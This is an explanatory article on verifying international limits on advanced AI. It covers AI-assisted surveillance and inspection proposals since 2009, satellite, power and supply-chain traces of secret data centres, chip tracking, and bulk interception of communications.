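# Using advanced AI to verify international limits on AI: surveillance, inspection and the detection of secret projects

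## The proposal and the problem it answers

Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Nuclear arms control has relied on it for more than fifty years. An international limit on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would rely on it too, because a government that limits its own research will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. Since 2009, several authors have proposed giving part of this work to AI. In one version, an AI searches intercepted messages and other records for forbidden research. In another, it inspects a sensitive site and sends out no information except reports of violations.

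Suppose two rival states agree not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Each gives the other a list of its large data centres and lets the other visit them. Both governments will still worry that the other has left a site off its list. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, a conversation about checking such agreements, one speaker imagines a signatory that promises to comply but continues its work in an underground military bunker. That would be a secret project, meaning the development of advanced AI that one party hides from the others when an agreement forbids it or requires states to declare it.

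The suspicion does harm even where no such bunker exists. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak verification makes cheating less risky and gives a state that expects its rival to cheat a reason to cheat first. The argument assumes that each state would rather break the deal than be the only one keeping it, which seems true of two rivals who think AGI could decide the contest between them. So an honest state also benefits from good verification, because it needs a way to show that it is hiding nothing.

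### Declared sites and undeclared ones

Checking the sites a state has declared is a different task from finding undeclared ones. Baker describes how both work under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors visit, measure the material, compare the building with its stated layout and keep it under surveillance. These checks can all succeed while the state runs an undeclared plant elsewhere. To find that plant, inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information, and they then try to gain access to the suspected site.

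The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker records, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each missed case, someone discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it produced a bomb. But Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the rules considerably. Baker finds no known major failure under the strengthened system, though the evidence is thin. He counts at most a few serious attempts at violation, and his count could not include violations that nobody noticed.

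Evidence about either sort of site usually comes from three sources. National technical means are a state's own ways of watching others without their consent, chiefly satellites and the interception of communications. Verification of some American and Soviet arms limits relied on satellites and, presumably, spies. On-site inspection sends outsiders to the site with the host's agreement. According to Uppsala University (2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. The third source is insiders, such as agents, defectors and employees who decide to talk.

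For AI, these sources would only partly make up for one another's gaps. Satellite images can reveal a large building with a large power supply, but not what the computers inside are doing. An inspector might be able to find that out, but only if someone lets them in. An insider may know of a building that satellite surveillance has missed, but may also be wrong or lying.

No combination of the three gives certainty, and how much doubt to accept is a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties needed inspections for the doubtful cases. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number according to how much uncertainty it would accept, and neither number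 came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspections.

Khrushchev was reluctant because inspections also give spies an opening. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines what arms control scholars call the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

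### Why AGI looked harder to police than the bomb

The hardest step in making a nuclear bomb is getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium. Both materials are rare and give off radiation, which helps inspectors. According to Baker, the IAEA focuses on tracking them for these reasons. AI research has no obvious equivalent to these materials.

In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI research can proceed with only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so verifying an agreement would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" across the territory of every participating state. They were also concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design their own successors and technical progress speeds up enormously. A state that started this process a few months before its rivals might end up many technological generations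 ahead of them. Other states can respond to a breach of a nuclear treaty with sanctions, but a state that had completed a covert intelligence explosion might be able to withstand them.

Shulman and Armstrong thought the same dangers gave states more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because a careless project in any country could cause a catastrophe for all of them. They also saw a possible way out through AI itself. If early AI systems caused no disaster but gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone afterwards. Enforcement by powers that already dominate is very different from two equals checking each other.

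Shulman and Armstrong's picture of a few researchers and some hardware has proved only partly right. Building the leading models takes thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres, along with large amounts of electricity and cooling, and Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event". Baker studied rules for this kind of training and concluded that the main foreseeable difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, if governments and companies first made substantial preparations, including ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. But compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is only a stand-in for what states fear. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same number of chips, and Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities from extra computation after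 training. If the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, the problem will become more like the one Shulman and Armstrong described.

### The proposal from 2009 to 2015

The idea that AI might help verify treaties predates concern about AGI treaties. In the 1980s, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, published a book edited by Allan Din in which contributors discussed applying AI to the verification of arms control for ordinary weapons.

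Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) took up a dispute about regulating AI. Some writers wanted regulation to slow the field down. Others replied that any such attempt must fail because research would move to whichever country regulated least, and they often cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman examined how intelligent software differed from the nuclear case. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), one of his points was that AGI technology could itself make cooperation more feasible. Narrow AI (AI built for a limited task, such as transcribing speech) and early forms of AGI could analyse what governments collect through mass surveillance and wiretapping, which might make it easier to ensure that nobody was developing anything more advanced.

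The suggestion addresses a real bottleneck, because a state can record far more conversation than its analysts could listen to. Evidence of a secret project could be in those recordings without anyone hearing it. However, the survey relays the suggestion only as a possibility, and does not explain what the machines would look for or how often they would be wrong.

Others took up the idea cautiously. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, cited the 2009 paper for a domestic version of the point, which is that as government surveillance improves, private developers have less chance of staying hidden until they succeed. The essay also quoted the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wrote in 2010 that verifying a ban on AI-driven weapons was "a task beyond the capability of international institutions". Tomasik listed better verification among the things that might avert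 an arms race, but did not say how to achieve it.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered a future in which software can imitate individual human brains closely enough to do almost any mental work, and anyone can copy that software freely. Groups of copies that share stable values might then staff whole governments. Shulman imagined two such governments that distrust each other and want to restrict a dangerous technology. Their treaty would fail without inspection, so they send joint teams of copies from both sides to look for violations on each other's territory. The teams can communicate with the outside only in short, public messages, so a state could admit them without fearing that a rival would use what they saw to attack it.

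Sotala and Yampolskiy restated this for "machine intelligences" in general, which would serve as trustworthy inspectors. These inspectors would be free to communicate only information about treaty violations, and would not endanger state secrets even with unlimited access to them. Most later readers will have met the idea in this form, but it omits that Shulman's inspectors were copies of known minds, drawn from each of the parties, whose loyalties could be exhaustively tested beforehand. An AI trained by one party does not come with these assurances.

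### Two ideas under one heading

The survey places both suggestions in a section called "International mass surveillance", along with Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AGI Nanny", an AI guardian for the whole world. That heading describes the 2009 suggestion well but is a poor description of the 2010 one.

AI analysis of surveillance data lets a state monitor more than it otherwise could. A state can use it to find undeclared sites through its own national technical means, whether or not the other side agrees. The search reduces the privacy of everyone whose calls and messages it includes, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with AI.

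An AI inspector is an AI given access to a site or its records to check compliance and report the result. To limit what an inspection reveals, Shulman proposes restricted reporting, a rule that lets the inspector send out only a short, fixed type of message, such as "violation" or "no violation". The host must agree to let the inspector in, and the restriction is meant to make that easier to accept. It helps most at known sites with secret contents, such as weapons laboratories. On its own, it does not help locate an undisclosed bunker.

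Surveillance and inspection could work together, with surveillance finding a suspicious building and an inspector determining what happens inside. But either can fail even when the other works. A state might have excellent surveillance but no way to resolve its suspicions short of a confrontation, while two other states might fully trust their inspectors but send them to the wrong places.

### What Sotala and Yampolskiy made of it

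Nearly all the doubts in the 2015 survey concern surveillance. Sotala and Yampolskiy called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic, expected major political resistance to it, and thought public opinion at the time was unlikely to support a far-reaching network because of AGI risk alone.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure that elaborate surveillance would be needed. Several writers, including McGinnis and the economist James Miller, had argued that AGI is much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which less elaborate surveillance might plausibly detect. The growth of data centres has so far supported their view. They also noted that governments and companies were collecting more and more information about people for reasons unrelated to AI. If that trend continued, a treaty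 might be able to use systems already in place.

Privacy was a practical concern as well as a moral one. The philosopher Mark Walker had warned that people would sabotage a surveillance system that intruded on them too much, and had suggested software that would edit out pictures of people and leave in pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this impossible to do effectively, because researchers kept finding ways to identify individuals in supposedly anonymous data. They did not raise the same objection to Shulman's inspectors, where it would have been weaker because a one-word verdict contains far less information than an edited video.

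Another difficulty was that nobody could say exactly what the watchers should look for. Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt had argued that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed. Recent proposals often avoid this problem by counting compute, which measures a project's size but, as already mentioned, is a weaker guide to what the project can produce.

Regulation also faced political obstacles. One state outside the agreement might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Miller feared that secret programmes would be so easy to run that most signatories would cheat. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that rules would fail if people working in the field saw them as a nuisance and followed only their letter. They still favoured regulation, because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios and the world had brought many other technologies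 under international rules. They left open which form of regulation would work best and did not specifically endorse surveillance.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

Verification now has its own literature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor of the institute where Shulman wrote, proposed a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes methods for locating and monitoring existing AI chips. The preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, states that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify every party's compliance. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wants a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to *AI 2027’s author returns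 with a plan to change the ending*.

Daley examines a more limited agreement, in which both countries would declare any training run above a set amount of compute but could continue developing AI. He treats AI as the subject of the agreement, a tool for monitoring it, and a help to anyone evading it. He therefore retains Shulman's 2009 suggestion while recognizing its drawbacks. Daley also acknowledges that his analysis assumes a shared wish for restraint, which verification cannot create.

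Governments have not gone that far, and no treaty limiting AGI is in force. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. At a September summit that produced no major breakthroughs, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI of any kind, and the Chinese statement uses only the term "AI". In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military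 decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

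## What a secret AI project leaves to be seen, and how AI can search for it

A secret project needs chips, electricity and cooling just as an open one does, and somebody has to buy, ship and install the equipment. All of this leaves traces that a rival can look for from outside. Bigger projects leave more traces, so much of the argument about secret projects is about how big one has to be.

### The physical and commercial traces

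The search for a secret project starts with the chips, because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with access to these companies' records could estimate fairly well how many AI chips exist. Tracking the chips after they leave the factory is harder, because a rack of them looks much like other server equipment.

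Electricity use can also reveal a data centre, which draws a large and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use far less power at night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a foreign state could obtain the grid operator's data through espionage or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. The host could respond by putting the data centre inside a power station. A steady load is also weak evidence of a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock too, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have counted 137 in the United States.

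Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for: clusters of cooling towers with large round fans, neat rows of backup generators beside the main hall, and usually a substation nearby. Satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres show most of these features, but the smaller fans on air-cooled units require a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

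The heat itself is harder to use. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because computers stay warm even inside a disguised building. But Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that thermal images from the Landsat-8 satellite have a resolution of only 100 metres, so a single pixel could cover a small data centre and its neighbours. A newer commercial satellite has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which would help to show that a particular building is hot but not why.

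Construction takes months or years, so a satellite has many chances to photograph it. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show land being cleared and large buildings going up. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company announcements at two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the announced timetables did not always match what was on the ground.

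Purchases leave records too. A sudden rise in chip imports, far beyond what a country's declared data centres need, would be suspicious. Banks can report unusual payments to chip suppliers, much as they already report suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues expect a cheating state to use shell companies, older chips or chips made at home. But public documents sometimes reveal more than their authors intended. For *Hardwired Repression* (2026), C4ADS searched Chinese government documents from 2024 and 2025 and found references to American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects across Xinjiang.

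### A worked example with ten thousand chips

Suppose a state hides 10,000 AI chips in one building. Each can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, which is about the speed of an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of full speed. The project runs for 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds:

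10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.6 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the usual measure of the size of a training run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the site draws 14 megawatts (MW). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the 6 MW that 5,000 H100s need to the consumption of about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, the hidden site uses as much electricity as roughly 13,000 homes.

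Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train. The hidden project could use six times as much. Leading developers seldom disclose the size of their current training runs, but the size of their data centres gives some idea of how large those runs could be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes a survey called *data centers*. The largest site it lists is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 MW. Running as efficiently as the hidden project, Colossus 2 could perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days, and could complete the project's six months of work in about 29 hours.

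The power a secret project needs also depends on the type of chip it uses. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, so a secret project with equally modern chips would need only about 8 MW. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses about 2.1 kilowatts for the same amount, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. With those chips, the project would need 21 MW. A state that has to rely on less efficient hardware therefore has more electricity and heat to hide.

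This project is small by the standards of 2026, but some of the proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten list would still forbid it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a total that 10,000 chips would pass in about three days. Two other proposals would prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences above 10^25. The hidden site would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

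By the same arithmetic, the smallest cluster that could exceed MIRI's limit within 180 days would have about 160 chips and draw some 225 kilowatts. If a treaty set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, the smallest cluster inspectors would need to find would be a thousand times larger.

### How AI would search

It makes sense to begin the search by looking for new construction in free or low-resolution satellite images, and then buy sharp images of the places that have changed. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite images at between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one complete set of images of China, which covers 9.6 million square kilometres, would cost about $144 million.

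Environmental researchers already work in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025) describes a system that monitored livestock farms in Wisconsin. It located the farms from state permits and used software to analyse the previous day's satellite images, which had a resolution of three metres per pixel. The researchers then studied how two organisations responded to the system's recommendations. For a treaty, the software would also have to search areas without known sites, because people building a secret site would not apply for a permit in its name.

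The system would collect documents alongside the images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts use AI tools to search local permit databases. An application for an air-quality permit, for example, may list every backup generator and its capacity. Searching these records works well in the United States. In China, according to Tearline's *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China*, public texts mostly don't record the size and extent of industrial sites. A search there would therefore depend more heavily on images.

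The next step is to screen every building in a region. People label images of known data centres and of other buildings, and a program learns to tell the two apart. It then scores each building by how closely it resembles a data centre. According to Blockport's *China maps 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 turbines with AI*, researchers at Peking University and Alibaba used the same general method to locate those sites and turbines across the country, applying deep learning to high-resolution images. Data centres are harder to recognise than solar panels, which look distinctive and which nobody was trying to hide.

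Joshua Clymer built a classifier for data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten report how it did. It found every site in its test with a capacity above 10 MW. It missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are very few to draw conclusions from, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their own threshold for reliable detection, about 10,000 H100s, rests on this single analysis. The cooling equipment gives a reason to believe it, however. They describe how its appearance changes with the size of the site:

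| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

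A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them on such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips has no comparably unusual feature. The 14 MW project in the example is just large enough to detect, but the 8 MW version might not be.

Once the software has found probable data centres, it still has to work out which ones contain AI chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trains a model to do this using records of power capacity, cooling and equipment density. Few operators publicly confirm that their data centres do AI work, and the unconfirmed sites may be doing it too. The model therefore learns from confirmed AI sites and a larger group of unconfirmed ones, without assuming that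 the unconfirmed sites do no AI work. But the records come from public disclosures, and a secret project would publish either nothing or something false.

Recent AI probably helps most with cross-matching records. If the screening software picks out a warehouse with too much cooling equipment, another program can look up who owns the land, which companies share the owner's address, whether any of them imported servers and whether the local utility has built a new substation. A language model can do much of this even when the records are in several languages and spell a company's name differently. One odd record may mean nothing, but an odd combination, such as a food-storage company importing network switches, justifies a closer look.

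Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, describe a growing supply of such data, which they call "digital exhaust": the traces that people and objects leave in phone networks, sensors and commercial databases. Machine learning can find patterns in it much faster than people can. Shaw and colleagues also warn that language models create new ways to deceive, including planting data. A state that knows how the search works could file convincing paperwork for its secret site, or build decoys to waste the analysts' time.

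In the last step, people examine the cases that remain. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) shows how much ordinary checking this involves even when nobody is hiding a data centre. The study compared listed addresses with aerial images to see whether each one fell on a building that could plausibly be a data centre. Some addresses belonged to another building on the same campus, and some images were too old to show recent construction.

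An automated search would also need reviewers with enough expertise to notice absurd answers. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could use 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### What such searches have found so far

Epoch AI's survey is the best public test of how much an outsider can learn. Its analysts use the number and size of a site's cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers use. They counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google data centre in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They believe their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

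The method also works in China. At Horinger, Epoch AI's analysts dated the start of land clearing to October 2023. They judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly from the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above some of its cooling towers. By August 2026 they estimated that the site was using 170 MW and had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. No inspector had to enter the building, though the analysts also used company disclosures and other sources for the estimate.

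The survey covered about 15% of the world's AI compute when it began in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. That is fast progress for a small organisation using mostly public sources. But Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or existing databases, and it deliberately concentrates on large ones, so its coverage is not an estimate of the share of secret sites a spy agency would find. Most of the remaining compute is probably just in places Epoch AI has not studied yet.

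Outsiders sometimes find things that a government has not announced. In July 2021, for example, an analyst publicly identified a field of Chinese missile silos near Hami, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. A building full of computers is harder to identify because it lacks a silo's recognisable shape and obvious purpose. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a data centre's power use or the number and type of chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no satellite can see the chips but thinks broad estimates of capacity are possible, and Epoch AI's results support this for large sites with visible cooling. However, some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

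The IAEA has more experience of searching under a treaty. Wasil and colleagues say it routinely uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. They also cite research on applying machine learning to such images for non-proliferation, but give no detection rates. Even a high score on images from declared nuclear plants, where cameras record known equipment, would be a poor guide to the chance of finding a disguised data centre.

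### Can a large project stay hidden?

Shulman and Armstrong, like several other early writers, thought AGI research would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. In a post answering the objection that China or another signatory would cheat, MIRI argues that a large secret project would be difficult to hide. The agreement it proposes would combine audits of chip suppliers, satellite and power analysis, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. MIRI assumes that governments have come to see superintelligence as a threat to their survival and will therefore accept intrusive checks. On that assumption, it concludes that the checks could find the vast majority of existing chips.

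Some chips would escape. The post guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, while stressing that nobody knows. The lower figure is the size of the hidden project in the example above, and the upper one is about six times the current capacity of Horinger. Even the lower figure is enough to break the agreement's training limit in three days. MIRI expects the number to fall as chips wear out and thinks it would probably be too low to be a major concern, but this depends on the limit having a large safety margin, so that a state could exceed it many times over without coming close to superintelligence.

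*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is also fairly optimistic. It finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Some of these agreements would first require major investment in new equipment.

Teague and colleagues studied one of the more unusual places a state could hide an AI project, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Seawater would cool the chips and could carry away the heat without leaving a detectable warm patch on the surface. Maintenance would be the main problem. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, and common repairs involve unplugging parts by hand. A state would need a lot of spare equipment or a way to make repairs underwater.

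Building a cluster on the seabed would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Monitors can track those ships and watch the shipyards that make pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would be more likely to put its chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed, because technicians could come and go and deliveries would look normal.

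#### Smuggled chips

A secret project of 10,000 chips needs only a tiny part of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that 20.2 million leading AI chips exist, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. With more work, researchers could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred such projects, but nothing suggests that most of these chips are being hidden. Many belong to small companies that nobody has looked into.

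Smuggling is a less promising way to catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China produces in 2028, its output of AI computing power would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Some smuggling is acceptable under a treaty meant to stop a rival from overtaking everyone else, but not under one that forbids any project above a low limit.

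#### Training spread over many sites

The detection figures above assume that all the chips are in one place. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They argue that even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. Google had already trained a Gemini model across several data centres when they wrote. If the example project were divided the same way, it would have 20 sites of 500 chips, and each site would draw about 0.7 MW. Clymer's classifier found no site that small.

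Connecting the sites is becoming easier. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that a Chinese network joining 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl works in the data-centre business, and a claim about a network is weaker evidence than a leading model trained on it. Spreading out also adds to the risk of exposure, since every extra site needs staff, deliveries and data links, and any of them might lead investigators to the other sites.

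A state might also use its declared data centres to help a secret one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts and the developer adjusts the model based on the scores. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like normal use of a finished model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer could generate the attempts on the 95% of its chips that inspectors are monitoring and secretly calculate the adjustments on the other 5%, though it adds that existing verification proposals would make this somewhat harder. Searchers might therefore be wrong to dismiss a hidden site just because it could not train a model alone.

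#### Algorithms that need less compute

Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. The power needed would fall from 14 MW to about 1.6 MW and then to 0.17 MW, even if the chips didn't improve. A project that satellites can probably detect now would fit into one or two shipping containers by 2030.

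The estimate is an average over past progress, and the future rate could be higher or lower. MIRI's agreement would try to lower that rate by restricting research as well as chips. It would require developers to report medium-sized training runs and the code they use, so that inspectors could look for unapproved techniques. But early research that MIRI cites found that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. A small group could make many such innovations without using a site that satellites might detect.

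MIRI's other hope is that few people are capable of the work. The post's guess is that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, progress on leading algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. Checking on 500 people is easier than checking every building in a country. The post acknowledges that this would help less if AI systems took over the research, and they already do a growing share of it at the leading companies.

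The largest data centres are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. Scher and Thiergart note that developers with more chips can also benefit from better algorithms, so the most capable models may continue to come from the largest sites. If a treaty deals only with who leads, watching those sites may be enough. Under a halt, however, a secret project can continue to improve after the legal developers have stopped.

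Both sides of the dispute are therefore right about projects of different sizes. MIRI is persuasive about projects on the scale of the leading data centres of 2026, which a state could not build or power without others noticing. The earlier writers were wrong about what it would take to reach the frontier, but their fear does apply to projects that repeat old work with better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is actively hiding them, but cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if someone is.

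### Why track chips instead of buildings?

Scher and Thiergart recommend that a treaty focus on the chips, for three reasons. The first is that a state could probably hide the buildings. A site with 5,000 chips draws only about 6 MW, and hundreds of existing data centres have more capacity than that. A government could also use unusual sources of power, such as naval reactors. The United States has at least 100 of these, each able to produce at least tens of megawatts of electricity.

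Their second reason is that chips are closer than data centres to what the treaty regulates. More than 80% of the power used by data centres in 2024 went to work other than AI. If inspectors demanded access to every medium-sized data centre, they would spend most of their time in places with no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. States would resist this, and the inspectors would still end up counting chips.

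The third reason is the narrow supply chain. AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 factories, so monitoring them is much easier than searching a continent for unmarked buildings. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the paper repeats the recommendation.

To track chips, each state would first declare the ones it has. Inspectors would count them and install cameras to detect any removal. Other inspectors would watch the chip factories and follow new chips to declared data centres. Future chips might also help establish their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay in each answer would set a maximum distance between the chip and the server. But anyone who extracted the secret digital key that identifies a chip could make another device answer in its place.

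AI has a more modest role here than in searching satellite images. It could compare factory output with shipping documents, resale records and inspectors' counts, and flag chips that appear twice or disappear between two owners. This is mainly bookkeeping, but it would have to cover 20 million chips. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it or for what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs rules requiring companies to identify their customers if it wants to know how China uses computing power.

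Koopmanschap and Barten give another reason to prefer tracking chips. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, hidden buildings become harder to find, but inspectors can monitor chips already in the system as easily as before. If every new chip entered the system, states would need to hunt for hidden stocks only when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility, not whether governments and companies would agree to these measures.

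Tracking also misses chips that a state hid before the first inventory. China is developing its own chip industry, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestically made AI chips. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. They would also have to revise the definition of an AI chip as technology changed. MIRI's summary mentions a growing market in chips designed only to run finished models, which a determined state might manage to use for training.

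Scher and Thiergart want states to monitor data-centre construction too. An inventory of chips would make this monitoring more useful. Without one, an analyst who finds no secret data centres cannot tell whether there are none or the search missed them. If records showed that at most 30,000 chips were missing, the analyst would know roughly how large the biggest secret project could be, and could judge whether satellites had any chance of finding it.

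## AI analysis of intercepted communications and interviews

A project small enough to avoid detection by satellite still needs staff. At the hidden site with 10,000 chips, technicians would have to order spare parts, and some would tell their families why they had moved to a remote province. Shulman suggested in 2009 using AI to search intercepted calls and messages for such traces.

The suggestion relies on bulk interception, the collection of a whole population's or channel's communications without first naming a suspect. Intelligence agencies did this for decades before they had language models, which have transformed some stages of the work but barely changed others.

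### From a tapped cable to a list of suspects

An agency needs access to a channel before AI can analyse the communications it carries, however good the language model is. *Investigatory Powers Bill* (Anderson, 2016), an official review of British surveillance powers, described how the signals intelligence agency GCHQ taps individual links inside the cables that carry internet traffic. About 100,000 such links then connected the global internet. GCHQ could reach only a tiny fraction of them at any time, so it picked those most likely to carry something useful.

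GCHQ then discarded most of what it had collected, using two methods. One compared the traffic in near real time with a list of known telephone numbers and email addresses, and kept only the matches. The other ran on far fewer links and searched for combinations of three or four criteria, which could include the content of a message. GCHQ used this second method to look for people who might be breaching United Nations sanctions, the closest example in the review to checking a treaty. With either method, analysts had to know in advance which number, address or combination of criteria to look for.

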